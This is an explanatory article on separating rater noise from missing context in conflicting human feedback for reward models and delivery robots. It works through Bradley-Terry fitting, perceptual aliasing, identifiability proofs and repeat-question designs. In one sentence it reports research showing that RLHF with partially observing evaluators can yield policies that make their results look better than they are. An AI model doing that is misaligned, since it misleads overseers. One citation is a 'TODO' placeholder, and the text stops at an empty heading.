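# Telling overseer noise from missing context in conflicting human feedback

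## The problem of one situation with two verdicts

Many AI systems learn what to do from people's judgements of their behaviour. For example, a delivery robot asks permission to act and a person says yes or no. Raters compare two answers from a chatbot, and developers train the chatbot to give answers like the preferred ones. The learner is the system that receives the feedback, and the overseer is the person who gives it, called a rater when the task is to label stored items.

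Sometimes the learner receives both a yes and a no for what it represents as the same action in the same situation. One explanation is overseer noise, where the person made a mistake and might answer differently if shown the same case again with the same information. The other is missing context, where the person responded, perhaps consistently, to something the learner does not represent. The learner receives the same mixed answers in either case, but the remedies differ. Noise calls for averaging over many answers, while missing context calls for adding a feature to the learner's representation or asking the overseer a question.

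### Feedback and the reward model

Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, used four signals for feedback on single actions. A robot that must ask first receives an approval or a disapproval (a refusal). A robot that acts under supervision receives an override if the person takes over, and no feedback otherwise. Their robot estimates how likely each signal is for each situation and action, so a mixed history becomes a probability between 0 and 1.

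Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for training chatbots, usually relies on pairwise preferences, in which raters choose between two responses. Developers fit a reward model, a function that assigns each response a number, to predict the raters' choices. They then tune the chatbot to score highly on the reward model. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies an assumption in this method that aggregating raters' answers recovers the true signal when they disagree.

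Most reward models connect scores to choices through the Bradley-Terry model. For a prompt *x* and two responses *a* and *b*, with rewards *r(x, a)* and *r(x, b)*, the probability that a rater prefers *a* is

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The formula's prediction depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes nothing. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) sets out the assumption behind the formula, which is that a rater values each response at its reward plus a random disturbance, always drawn from the same fixed distribution. The formula therefore treats disagreement as noise with the same spread everywhere.

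Fitting the model means choosing rewards that make the observed choices as probable as possible, which comes down to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026)'s description of it, logistic regression on reward differences. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the raters prefers *a* to *b*, and write *z* for the reward gap between them. The average loss on this pair is

$$-\,p\log\sigma(z) - (1-p)\log\big(1-\sigma(z)\big).$$

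Its derivative with respect to *z* is σ(*z*) − *p*. A model that is free to set this one gap therefore settles where σ(*z*) = *p*, which gives

$$z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

When raters are unanimous, the gap has no upper limit and grows until regularisation or the end of training stops it. At 90% agreement the gap is 2.2, at 70% it is 0.85, and at an even split it is zero. As Fang and colleagues point out, the Bradley-Terry model can express conflict only as a smaller gap. A gap of 0.85 is equally consistent with every rater finding *a* slightly better and choosing somewhat unreliably, and with seven raters in ten finding *a* far better while the other three find it far worse.

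### Perceptual aliasing

Missing context can be stated exactly. Let *S* be the set of real situations and *X* the set of situations that the learner can tell apart. The learner's representation is a map φ from *S* to *X*, and the learner chooses its action from φ(*s*) alone, never from *s*. If φ sends two real situations to the same perceived situation, the learner has to treat them alike. The approval rate that it observes for action *a* in a perceived situation *x* is then a mixture:

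$$P(\text{yes} \mid x, a) = \sum_{s:\,\varphi(s)=x} P(s \mid x)\; P(\text{yes} \mid s, a).$$

An approval rate strictly between 0 and 1 can arise because the overseer answers inconsistently within each real situation, because the overseer answers consistently within each situation but differently across them, or from a mix of the two. The sum on the right distinguishes these cases, but the learner observes only the total on the left.

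Whitehead and Ballard (1991), in *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error*, called the overlap between real and internal states perceptual aliasing. They used the term broadly, since in their block-moving robot one real state could also produce several internal ones, depending on where the robot directed its attention. Chrisman's *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* (1992) describes the narrower, harmful case, in which situations that look the same to immediate perception require different responses. In Chrisman's example, a robot sees only forwards, but whether it should back up depends on whether there is a battery charger behind it.

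Whitehead and Ballard showed the harm in a small task. Seven states lie in a row before a goal worth a reward of 5,000, and the best policy is to move right every time. They made the third and sixth states, five steps and two steps from the goal, look identical to the learner. The learner gave the merged state a value between the two true values, too high for the far state and too low for the near one. Even when it started with the best policy, the learner abandoned it once the policy was free to adapt. Just past the far state, it tended to step back towards the overvalued merged state instead of on towards the goal.

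The rewards in that task were deterministic, so the inconsistency came entirely from the map. More recent agents remain vulnerable to this problem. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) reports that every method tested did worse as places in a maze looked more alike, which is called aliasing. At the highest level of aliasing, the best agent reached the goal in 66% of trials and the weakest in 38%, which was 84% and 73% of their respective success rates in the default setting.

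The same reasoning applies to reward models. A chatbot's developers can see a user's text and clicks, but not the user's goals, beliefs or mood. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) concludes that a reward model without memory cannot distinguish cases whose current observations are the same, and can therefore be structurally misspecified. More data of the same kind would not fix the misspecification.

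Designers often accept some aliasing on purpose, because a representation that kept every detail would be mostly irrelevant to the task and would slow planning and learning. Whitehead and Ballard's robot managed with 20 bits of input. Aliasing becomes a problem when the overseer's answers depend on a discarded detail.

### The delivery robot and the closed door

A simple case adapted from work on competence-aware systems (robots that learn from feedback how much to do unaided) illustrates both explanations. A delivery robot in an office building asks for permission each time it needs to open a closed door. After 30 requests, it has 21 approvals and 9 refusals. The robot represents each door only as "closed door".

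In the noise world, the robot can open every door in the building, and yes is always the right answer. The overseer is distracted and answers wrongly 30% of the time. The 9 refusals are mistakes, spread randomly across the doors.

In the context world, the overseer never errs. The robot can push doors open but cannot pull them, and the overseer refused exactly the 9 of 30 requests that involved pull doors. The robot cannot tell the two kinds of door apart, so the refusals look as scattered to it as random errors would.

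The counts are invented, but the doors come from Basich and colleagues, who used them to illustrate that correct and perfectly consistent feedback can look random to a robot without the relevant feature. They assume a nearly consistent overseer, who has only a small probability of answering two identical queries differently. The overseer in the context world meets that condition perfectly. The robot would still judge the condition broken, because it treats some different queries as identical.

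In the mixture formula, the probability of approval in the noise world is 0.7 at every door. In the context world it is 1 at push doors and 0 at pull doors, so if three doors in ten are pull doors, the overall probability is also 0.7. If pull doors also turn up independently of one another, any particular sequence of 21 approvals and 9 refusals has the same probability, 0.7²¹ × 0.3⁹, in both worlds. A thousand more requests would only make the estimate of 0.7 more precise. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves a general result of this kind for anonymous yes-or-no labels.

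A Bradley-Terry reward model does no better. If each approval counts as a preference for opening over waiting, the fitted gap is log(21/9), or about 0.85 in favour of opening. In the noise world this gap reflects the overseer's reliability, but in the context world it is wrong for every door, because the true gap is large and positive at push doors and large and negative at pull doors.

### What a wrong diagnosis costs

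Suppose the robot is in the context world and averages the feedback. A gap of 0.85 is still positive, so a policy that maximises reward tries to open every closed door. It always fails at the same three doors in ten, the pull doors, so people who work behind them never get a parcel, even though the success rate across the building is a tolerable 70%. The perceived situation "closed door" has become a blind spot, because it covers some real situations in which the robot's preferred action is unacceptable.

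A more cautious robot makes the opposite mistake. With approval stuck at 70%, it may keep asking, or hand every closed door to a person, including the push doors it could have managed alone. *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) describes a self-driving car that waits behind an obstacle for oncoming traffic to clear. When other cars queue up behind, the person inside feels social pressure and takes over. The queue doesn't affect whether the manoeuvre is safe, so the designers had no technical reason to represent it. Without it, the overrides look like noise, and the car hands over control in situations it could have handled.

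Averaging can also hide a large harm to a minority behind a small gain for everybody else. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Its developers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content. If 80% of users are in that group and everybody answers according to income, without mistakes, the fitted reward gap is about 1.4 against mentioning the grant. Training then steers the chatbot away from mentioning it, which is slightly convenient for most users but a serious loss for students who need the grant to afford college.

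Suppose the robot is in the noise world and splits closed doors by colour into red, green and blue, with ten requests each. Colour has no effect on the answers, but the standard error of each estimated approval rate rises from about 8 percentage points to about 14, because each estimate now uses a third of the data. In roughly one such building in seven, at least one colour will get more refusals than approvals by chance. If that colour is green, the robot wrongly learns not to open green doors. If it then stops asking at green doors, it will get no further approvals to correct the mistake.

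The problem grows with every feature the robot tries. Five yes-or-no features make 32 kinds of door, but there are only 30 requests to spread among them. Basich and colleagues warn that uninformative features only multiply the states a planner must handle, and that a state with few observations can look inconsistent by chance. In the simulated campus deliveries in *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020), Basich, Svegliato and colleagues required at least 30 observations of a situation and action before their method would look for a missing feature.

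Large reward models can learn superstitions even when nobody chooses to split a situation into separate cases, because they have enough capacity to fit individual errors. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes reward models that memorise erroneous patterns from noisy preferences, and estimates that noise in public preference datasets ranges from minor to nearly 50%. The paper also notes that label noise is ambiguous where judgements are subjective, so some of the noise it counts may be disagreement caused by context that the datasets left out.

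More data corrects only one of the two mistakes. If the superstitious robot gets another thousand answers at green doors, the approval rate there will drift back to 70%. The same number of answers will make the averaging robot more confident in the same wrong policy.

### Where the missing variable can lie

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for any information that affects people's feedback but is not an input to the reward model. Their definition also covers noise, because they model a rater's mistakes as a hidden random quantity added to the value of each option. This is mathematically sound, but mistakes that vary randomly from one judgement to the next give the learner nothing stable to represent. Missing context in the narrower sense is a variable that someone could in principle record, and it can lie in three places.

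The missing context can be a variable in the situation that the overseer sees but the learner doesn't, such as the pull handle, or poor visibility at a crosswalk where the robot counts only nearby vehicles. If the robot has a suitable sensor, the remedy is to add the variable as a feature.

The variable can also be who is judging. Suppose all the doors are push doors, the day-shift overseer approved all 21 requests that came in by day, and a warier colleague refused all 9 that came in at night. The staff rota would explain this pattern, but inspecting the doors would not. Basich and colleagues found signs of this in preliminary data from two safety drivers in a prototype self-driving car. One feature of the driving situation had a correlation of 0.29 with a certain type of override by one driver, and of −0.04 with the same type by the other. Two drivers are too few to show how common such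 differences are. The variable can also be the instructions that raters received. In one part of Anthropic's dataset of chatbot comparisons, raters judged helpfulness, and in another they judged harmlessness. A single reward model trained on both parts has no input that indicates which standard applied.

Finally, the variable can be what the overseer could see. Suppose the overseer watches through the robot's camera, and on 9 occasions the corridor was too dark to show whether anyone was standing near the door. The overseer refused permission as a precaution, although the robot's other sensors had established that the way was clear. Adding "dark corridor" as a feature would make the refusals perfectly predictable, but it would also teach the robot to stay out of rooms it could safely have entered, because darkness affected what the overseer knew but made the door no harder to open. *When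 Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses RLHF with human evaluators who receive only partial observations, and proves that the training can then produce policies that make their results look better than they are.

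## What conflicting labels alone cannot reveal

The delivery robot's 70% approval rate fits both the noise world, where the error rate is 30%, and the context world, where three in ten doors are pull doors. These worlds are observationally equivalent, meaning that any given set of answers is equally likely in both. The equivalence depends on how little the robot records. It stores one yes or no per request, and these labels are anonymous, with no indication of who gave them and no second answer about the same door.

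More labels don't help. By Bayes' rule, a new answer changes the odds between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the other, and here it never is. The robot therefore keeps the odds it started with. If its designers set them at ten to one in favour of noise, they are still ten to one after a million requests.

A continuous range of cases between the two worlds also gives the same approval rate. For example, if a quarter of the doors are pull doors and the overseer errs 10% of the time, the approval rate is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

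### Three quantities behind one approval rate

Saravanan and colleagues worked out exactly what anonymous labels cannot reveal. They count a yes as +1 and a no as −1, so labels that are 70% approvals average 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. They assume each label depends on a hidden type *z*, a stable influence on the answer such as the rater's values or understanding of the task. They attach the type to the rater but note that it can also represent hidden context, which in the door example is the handle. Their argument also applies to the doors because it requires only a new, independent draw of the type for each label.

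For a given type, the overseer's real response is yes, no or neither. "Neither" covers ties, refusals to judge and options the overseer can't compare. Let *a(z)* be the probability of neither, and *m(z)* the average response, with neither counted as 0. A yes or a no occurs with probability 1 − *a(z)*, so |*m(z)*| ≤ 1 − *a(z)*. The interface accepts only yes or no, so in the model an overseer whose response is neither tosses a fair coin.

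Three quantities then describe the feedback on a query:

- The average direction, μ, is the mean of *m(z)* over all types. It is positive when yes outweighs no.
- Persistent disagreement, τ, is the variance of *m(z)* between types.
- Non-binary mass, α, is the mean of *a(z)*, or the share of responses that are really neither.

Persistent disagreement differs from the variance of the labels. An overseer who answers at random at every door produces highly variable labels, but τ is zero because *m(z)* is the same everywhere.

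The probability of a yes is (1 + μ)/2. Neither τ nor α appears in this formula, because the coin tosses cancel out on average and the differences between types disappear into the mean. Unlimited anonymous labels therefore make μ identifiable, but they leave a whole region of values open for the other two quantities. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the region consists of exactly the pairs of non-negative values that satisfy

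$$\alpha + |\mu| \le 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \tau + \alpha + \mu^2 \le 1.$$

No world falls outside the region. Averaging |*m(z)*| ≤ 1 − *a(z)* over the types gives |μ| ≤ 1 − α. Since *m(z)* lies between −1 and 1, its square is at most its absolute value, so the average of *m(z)*² is also at most 1 − α. The variance of *m(z)* is that average minus μ², which gives the bound on τ.

Every point inside the region is possible, because a world can be constructed for each one. If there is only one type, τ is zero. The largest τ comes from three types whose answers never vary: a share (1 − α + μ)/2 that always means yes, a share α that always means neither, and a share (1 − α − μ)/2 that always means no. Both constructions have the same μ and α, so any mixture of them does too. As the share of these fixed types in the mixture grows from 0 to 1, τ rises from zero to its maximum. A better estimator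 cannot shrink the region, because each point in it belongs to a world that would have produced the same labels.

For the robot, μ is 0.4, so α can be at most 0.6 and τ at most 0.84 − α. If the overseer always has a definite view, persistent disagreement (τ) can be anywhere from 0 to 0.84. The total variance of the labels is also 0.84 (1 − 0.4²), so persistent disagreement could account for anywhere from none to all of the variation. In the noise world, τ is 0 because the average response is 0.4 at every door. It is 0.84 in the context world, and 0.48 in the world where a quarter of the doors are pull doors and the error rate is 10%.

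At the limit of α = 0.6, the overseer has no view on 60% of requests and wants to approve the rest. The coin flip results in approval for half of the undecided requests, so the overall approval rate is 40% + 30% = 70%. The robot would then have no mistakes to average away and no pull doors to discover.

Lopsided feedback narrows the region but leaves the cause of the disagreement ambiguous. At 95% approvals, μ is 0.9 and τ can't exceed 0.19, but the refusals could still all be errors or all be correct. Only unanimous feedback removes the ambiguity, because α and τ must then both be zero.

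The fair coin is a favourable assumption. Saravanan and colleagues also consider overseers who lean one way when they have no view. The labels then average μ + *c*α, where *c* ranges from −1 (always no when undecided) to +1 (always yes), so even the average direction is no longer identifiable. Suppose the overseer has no view at 70% of the doors and approves those requests out of habit, but wants to refuse the other 30%. The robot receives 70% approvals, although the overseer never favoured opening a door.

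### Why no statistical test can help

Saravanan and colleagues show that no test on anonymous labels can reliably tell the noise world from the context world, even if it looks at runs of refusals or their exact number. Take any rule that looks at *n* anonymous labels and declares either "noise" or "context". Let *c* be the probability that it declares "context". The labels have the same distribution in both worlds, so *c* is the same in both. The rule errs with probability *c* in the noise world and 1 − *c* in the context world. These error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more for any *n*.

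For example, suppose the robot declares "context" whenever it gets more than 9 refusals in 30 requests. This happens about 41% of the time in either world, so the rule is wrong about 41% of the time in the noise world and 59% in the context world. A rule that always declares "noise" is wrong only in the context world, but it is wrong there every time.

The same bound applies to decisions. If averaging is the right response in one world and adding a feature is right in the other, every rule that uses only anonymous labels is wrong at least half the time in one of them. In a simulation, Saravanan and colleagues created queries with three different correct treatments: averaging the answers, personalising the system, or asking for richer feedback. They matched the average directions across the three groups. Even with 512 anonymous labels per query, a rule using only those labels picked the correct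 treatment at a rate close to chance. They generated the data from the constructions in their proofs, so the simulation illustrates the theorem but is not evidence about real raters.

The bound applies to the worse of two equivalent worlds, so it doesn't imply that a designer is wrong half the time in practice. If nine buildings in ten resemble the noise world, a designer who always declares "noise" is right in 90% of buildings. But that accuracy comes from knowing how common each kind of building is, not from the labels.

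### Variance across users

Saravanan and colleagues make no assumption about the form of the noise. Reward models do, through the Bradley-Terry formula, so it might seem that a learner could subtract the known amount of randomness that formula implies and attribute the rest to differences between people.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) examined this possibility in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. They gave each type of user a separate reward function and assumed that every user chooses according to a known formula such as Bradley-Terry. They wanted to estimate how much the reward gap between two responses varies across user types, because they could use that variance to correct direct preference optimisation (DPO), which tunes a chatbot on raters' choices without fitting a separate reward model.

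They prove that no M-estimator can consistently recover the variance from anonymous data. An M-estimator picks the value that minimises a total loss over the data points, and the class includes maximum likelihood and most practical learning methods. A consistent estimator converges to the true value as the data grow. The proof shows that the expected loss depends on the users only through their average probability of choosing one response over the other. Populations with the same average therefore lead to the same estimate, even if their variances differ.

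For example, every user in one population might prefer response *a* to response *b* 70% of the time, so everyone has a reward gap of 0.85 and the variance is zero. In another population, half the users might choose *a* 90% of the time while the other half choose at random, which gives reward gaps of 2.2 and 0 and a variance of about 1.2. Both populations choose *a* in 70% of comparisons, so for a single pair of responses, any method would receive the same data from either population, and the restriction to M-estimators makes no difference. Reward models that fit both a mean and a variance to each response have the same problem.

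The average gap also differs between the two populations, at 0.85 in one and 1.1 in the other. Shirali and colleagues show that even the ranking of responses by average reward can't be learned without information about the annotators. In one proof, they start with any population, multiply everyone's rewards by a large number such as 100, and add indifferent users until the original users make up only 1% of the total. The average rewards stay the same, but 99% of the answers are coin flips. As the multiplier grows, the data approach pure coin flips whatever the ranking was, so no fixed amount of data is enough to learn the ranking for every population.

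This proof relies on populations in which a tiny group has extremely strong preferences. It wouldn't apply if a developer could rule out such populations, but doing so would require grounds beyond the choices themselves. Shirali and colleagues suggest that additional assumptions might make user types identifiable from anonymous data.

### Assumptions that link situations

The theorems treat each query alone. In the model of Saravanan and colleagues, any permitted combination of τ and α at one query can occur alongside any permitted combination at another, so the answers a robot gets about lifts, ramps and corridors don't help it with doors. The bound on tests therefore still holds when the learner pools anonymous labels from many queries. To learn about one query from answers to others, the learner has to assume some relation between situations.

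Economists often assume that the value of an option is a weighted sum of its known features, with weights that differ from person to person. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, applied this assumption to chatbots and kept Bradley-Terry noise. They found that even with these assumptions, one comparison per user is not enough to identify the distribution of weights. If half the users like long answers and the other half dislike them equally strongly, users' choices split evenly on every pair of answers. Users who don't care about length would produce the same even splits, no matter how many pairs were compared.

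A single choice among three options per user can remove this ambiguity. Suppose the answers are short, medium and long, with lengths coded as −1, 0 and 1. Users who are indifferent to length pick the medium answer a third of the time, while users who put a weight of +2 or −2 on length pick it only about 12% of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues draw on a general proof by Fox, Kim and colleagues (2011) that choices among several options identify the distribution of weights in this type of model if the features vary enough.

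Yes-or-no data can sometimes suffice too. *Nonparametric estimation in random coefficients binary choice models* (2009) develops a way to use choices between two options to estimate how preferences are distributed. The length example needs some further restriction to rule out the mirror-image populations. Knowing that every user dislikes factual errors would help, for instance. Developers could then add errors to the longer answer and observe how quickly its share of the choices falls. A population divided over length would switch to the shorter answer more gradually than one that doesn't care about length.

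Both approaches rely on the assumed form of the noise. A single group of users who answer at random but tend to avoid the middle option would also pick the medium answer 12% of the time. A gradual switch could come from one group whose random errors have a wider spread. The extra data rule out many explanations, but choosing among the rest depends on the assumption about noise.

Smoothness is a different kind of link, in which similar situations are supposed to have the same right answer. Zhu, Song and Liu (2021), in *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels*, assume that each item shares its true label with its two nearest neighbours. Let *p* be the share of items whose true label is yes, *e*₁ the rate at which a true yes becomes a no, and *e*₂ the rate at which a true no becomes a yes. The share of yes labels is

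$$P(\text{yes}) = p(1-e_1) + (1-p)e_2,$$

which is one equation with three unknowns. The assumption adds equations for neighbouring items, such as

$$P(\text{yes, yes}) = p(1-e_1)^2 + (1-p)e_2^2,$$

and a similar one with cubes for three items. Zhu and colleagues prove that patterns among up to three neighbours are enough to determine the error rates uniquely. In effect, the neighbours act as extra labels for the same item. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) reports an earlier result that also calls for at least three informative labels per item.

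The robot could apply this method if it knew which corridor each door was in and all the doors in a corridor had the same kind of handle. The overseer would approve all three of a set of doors in the same corridor about 34% of the time (0.7³) in the noise world and 70% of the time in the context world. The robot could tell the two worlds apart after a modest number of corridors.

The method assumes that handles within a corridor tend to be alike. If they vary randomly from door to door, the context world also gives 34%, and the robot wrongly concludes that the overseer is careless. The method also assumes that the overseer's errors on neighbouring doors are independent. If the overseer's attention lapses for a whole corridor, the noise world gives 70%, and the robot looks for a feature that doesn't exist. Finally, the robot has to use its own representation to judge which doors are similar,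 and that representation may lack the variable that matters.

### An assumed error rate

Knowing how often the overseer errs would settle the door example. Suppose the overseer gives the wrong answer with probability *e* at every door, and let *q* be the share of doors where yes is right. The approval rate is *q*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *q*)*e*. Setting this to 0.7 gives

$$q = \frac{0.7-e}{1-2e}.$$

The same labels then support a different conclusion for each assumed error rate:

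| Assumed error rate | Doors where yes is right | Refusals that are mistakes | Persistent disagreement, τ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 70% | 0% | 0.84 |
| 10% | 75% | 25% | 0.48 |
| 20% | 83% | 56% | 0.20 |
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Even this table assumes that the overseer is right more often than wrong. Without that assumption, the labels also fit a building where "no" is always the right answer and the overseer errs 70% of the time.

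*Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama, 2021) covers the general case, where labels can have any number of categories. Given the rate at which each true label turns into each other label, a learner can recover the true probabilities from the noisy ones. If neither the rates nor the true probabilities are known, many combinations of the two fit the data equally well. One combination, which corresponds to the top row of the table, treats the noisy probabilities as the true ones and sets the noise to zero.

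Designers can try to measure the error rate at anchor points, which are situations where the right answer is certain. Suppose the overseer refuses 10% of requests to pass through an open doorway, where yes is clearly right, and approves 10% of requests to use a fire exit, where no is clearly right. If designers assume the same 10% error rate for closed doors, they can infer that a quarter of those doors are pull doors.

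That step assumes that the error rate depends only on the right answer and not on the situation, as Zhang and colleagues state explicitly. The assumption is doubtful here because anchor points are likely to be easy cases. If the overseer errs 10% of the time at doorways but 30% of the time at closed doors, there are no pull doors. Context may also be missing at the doorways. If the refused ones lead to a server room that the robot must not enter, those refusals are correct and 10% overstates the noise.

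Zhang and colleagues' method assumes that every category has anchor points, but doesn't require anyone to pick them out by hand. It searches for the solution that makes the true labels of different situations as distinguishable as possible. It therefore treats any disagreement that remains in the most one-sided situations as noise.

Other learning methods also assume an error rate, often without measuring it. The competence-aware robots described earlier are designed for a nearly consistent overseer, so they fall near the top row, where every refusal points to a missing feature. A single Bradley-Terry reward model uses the same reward gap for all raters, so it belongs in the bottom row, where all disagreement is noise. A learner can't choose between the rows from single anonymous labels alone. It needs further evidence, such as a second answer about the same door or an option to give no verdict.

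## Which further measurements separate noise from context

The delivery robot's 21 approvals and 9 refusals are ambiguous because nothing links one label to another. If the robot knows which labels share a person or a door, it can check whether those labels agree more often than unrelated ones. Unlike random error, a stable cause produces this extra agreement. Interfaces that accept more than a yes or a no provide other information, but not all of it helps separate noise from context.

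### Asking the same person twice

Suppose a person answers the same query twice, and the learner knows that the two labels, *Y*₁ and *Y*₂, came from one person. It doesn't need to know who. Saravanan and colleagues assume that the person's type *z* stays the same and that, given the type, the two labels are independent draws from the same distribution. With a yes as +1 and a no as −1, each label then averages *m(z)*, and their product averages *m(z)*². Averaging over people gives

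$$E[Y_1Y_2] = E[m(z)^2] = \mu^2 + \tau,$$

because τ is the variance of *m(z)*. Each label has an overall average of μ, so subtracting μ² leaves the covariance of the two labels:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1, Y_2) = \tau.$$

Momentary errors in the two answers are independent, so they add nothing to the covariance between the answers. This makes persistent disagreement identifiable. With only the robot's anonymous labels, it could have been anywhere between 0 and 0.84.

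Disagreement rates give the same result in a form that is easier to measure. The product of two labels is +1 when they agree and −1 when they differ, so the probability that they differ is (1 − *E*[*Y*₁*Y*₂])/2. Labels from two different people are independent, so their product averages μ². This gives

$$D_{\text{different people}} = \frac{1-\mu^2}{2}, \qquad D_{\text{same person}} = \frac{1-\mu^2-\tau}{2},$$

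and the gap between the two rates is τ/2.

Suppose that every door in the building is a push door and that many overseers share the work. If each overseer errs 30% of the time, two overseers disagree about a request 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), and an overseer who is asked again contradicts their earlier answer just as often. If instead seven overseers in ten always approve and the other three always refuse, two overseers still disagree 42% of the time, but no overseer contradicts an earlier answer.

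The theorem concerns lasting differences between people but doesn't explain them. Saravanan and colleagues point out that a high τ may reflect different values, different readings of the task or different standards of evaluation. A person who makes the same mistake every time also adds to τ. Even so, a link between two labels has a large effect for so little information. Shirali and colleagues likewise find that minimal information about annotators can improve how well a chatbot fits a varied population.

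### Showing the same door again

In the context world there is only one overseer, whose answers differ because the doors differ. If the robot asks that overseer about "a closed door" twice, at a different door each time, the answers differ 42% of the time, as in the noise world. A learner that ran the repeat test this way would estimate τ as zero and average out refusals that were all correct. The robot has to ask again about the same occurrence of a closed door, so that the handle stays the same.

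The algebra still holds if *z* stands for the occurrence instead of the person. The covariance of two answers about the same door then equals the variance in average response between doors. This is an inference from the proof, since Saravanan and colleagues state the theorem only for repeats by the same annotator. The inference requires the two answers to be independent given the door and the overseer.

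Error rates of 0%, 10%, 20% and 30% all fitted the robot's original labels, but they predict that the overseer will contradict an earlier answer about the same door 0%, 18%, 32% and 42% of the time, respectively.

The robot needs very few repeat requests to tell the two extreme worlds apart, especially if it returns to doors where it was refused. The overseer always refuses a second request at such a door in the context world, but does so with probability 0.3 in the noise world. If the robot repeats its request at three such doors and is refused each time, the result has a probability of 0.3³, or 2.7%, in the noise world, so it favours the context world by 37 to 1. Designers who started at ten to one in favour of noise should now favour context by almost four to one. A million anonymous labels would not have changed their initial odds. If the overseer approves even one request at a door where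 it previously refused, that rules out the pure context world, though not a mixed one in which some doors are pull doors and the overseer sometimes errs.

Repeating a request holds the context fixed only if the overseer gets the same information both times. If a corridor was crowded at the first request and empty at the second, the two answers concern different occurrences at the same door. A recording keeps the occurrence the same but can omit information that was available on site. If the video crops out the handle, the overseer may approve a door that they correctly refused on site, and the reversal will look like noise.

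### Crossing doors, overseers and repeats

Repeats by one overseer at one door measure how much noise there is, but not where the rest of the disagreement comes from. A crossed design does both. Several overseers each judge the same set of recorded doors, and each of them judges every door at least twice. If the designers choose doors and overseers at random, the variance of a label splits into four parts:

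$$1-\mu^2 = V_{\text{door}} + V_{\text{overseer}} + V_{\text{interaction}} + V_{\text{noise}}.$$

The door component comes from differences between doors that affect all overseers' judgments in the same way. The overseer component comes from differences in how readily overseers approve in general. The interaction comes from particular overseers treating particular doors differently. Noise is the variation that remains when the same overseer judges the same door again.

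By the same algebra as before, the disagreement rate of any pair of labels is half the sum of the components that the two labels don't share. Each component then follows from a comparison of rates:

- *V*<sub>noise</sub> is twice the disagreement rate for the same door and the same overseer.
- *V*<sub>door</sub> is twice the amount by which disagreement falls when two different overseers judge the same door instead of different doors.
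- *V*<sub>overseer</sub> is twice the amount by which disagreement about two different doors falls when one overseer judges both.
- *V*<sub>interaction</sub> is what is left of 1 − μ².

Four buildings can have the same 70% approval rate for different reasons. In the first, the overseers err 30% of the time. In the second, three doors in ten are pull doors. In the third, three overseers in ten refuse everything. In the fourth, each overseer refuses a different three doors in ten, perhaps because each knows about meetings in different rooms. Every door in the fourth building gets the same share of refusals.

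| Building | Same door, same overseer | Same door, different overseers | Different doors, same overseer | Different doors and overseers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random errors | 42% | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| Pull doors | 0% | 0% | 42% | 42% |
| Wary overseers | 0% | 42% | 0% | 42% |
| Private knowledge | 0% | 42% | 42% | 42% |

Anonymous labels from separate requests correspond to the last column, which is the same in every row. Designers can use the other columns to decide where to look for the missing variable. If the door component is large, they should look for a feature of the situation. If the overseer component is large, they should compare the overseers' standards and instructions. A large interaction means that predicting the answer requires both a description of the door and the name of the overseer.

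Crossing overseers with situations matters because work schedules often tie the two together. If one overseer handles all the daytime requests and another handles all the night ones, a difference in their feedback could come from the overseers or from the night conditions. Having the daytime overseer also judge recordings from the night separates these explanations.

The design needn't be large to be informative. Ten doors, five overseers and two repeats make 100 judgements. But a thousand judgements of the same ten doors would still be a sample of only ten doors, and if three doors in ten are pull doors, a sample of ten misses them altogether about 3% of the time.

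### An option to give no verdict

Repeating a question doesn't show how often the overseer has no view. The robot's labels also fitted an overseer who has no view on 60% of requests, tosses a coin for those and approves the rest. If the overseer lacks a view at random, regardless of the door, two answers about the same door differ 42% of the time, as in the noise world.

A button for "no view" separates these cases, since the overseer would press it 60% of the time in one and never in the other. Saravanan and colleagues prove that this option identifies the non-binary mass α, which is the share of abstentions. The average direction μ is the share of yes answers minus the share of no answers. Persistent disagreement remains unknown. If missing context caused the conflict, the overseer would never press the button either, so abstentions alone can't separate noise from pull doors. The robot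 needs both repeats and abstentions to identify all three quantities.

Repeating a question that allows abstention also helps show whether the overseer abstains at the same doors each time or at random. If the overseer lacks a view at the same 60% of doors every time, two requests at a randomly chosen door both end in abstention 60% of the time. If the overseer instead abstains independently on 60% of requests, both end in abstention 36% of the time. Saravanan and colleagues show, in their version for annotators, that such repeats identify how much the tendency to abstain varies between types, and whether the types that abstain more also lean towards yes or no.

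A single "no view" button still combines different reasons for not choosing. An overseer who means "either is fine" needs nothing more, while one who means "I can't tell from here" may need more information. The proofs show that a single button identifies only the total share of these responses, while separate buttons identify the share of each. These results assume that people use the buttons as intended. The estimate of α will be too high if overseers press "no view" to save time, and too low if they feel obliged to decide.

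Reward models can also accept ties. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, add a tie option to the Bradley-Terry model because preference data contain frequent ties as well as noisy labels. They call such data "ternary preferences", a term other researchers use for a choice among three responses.

### Choices among three options

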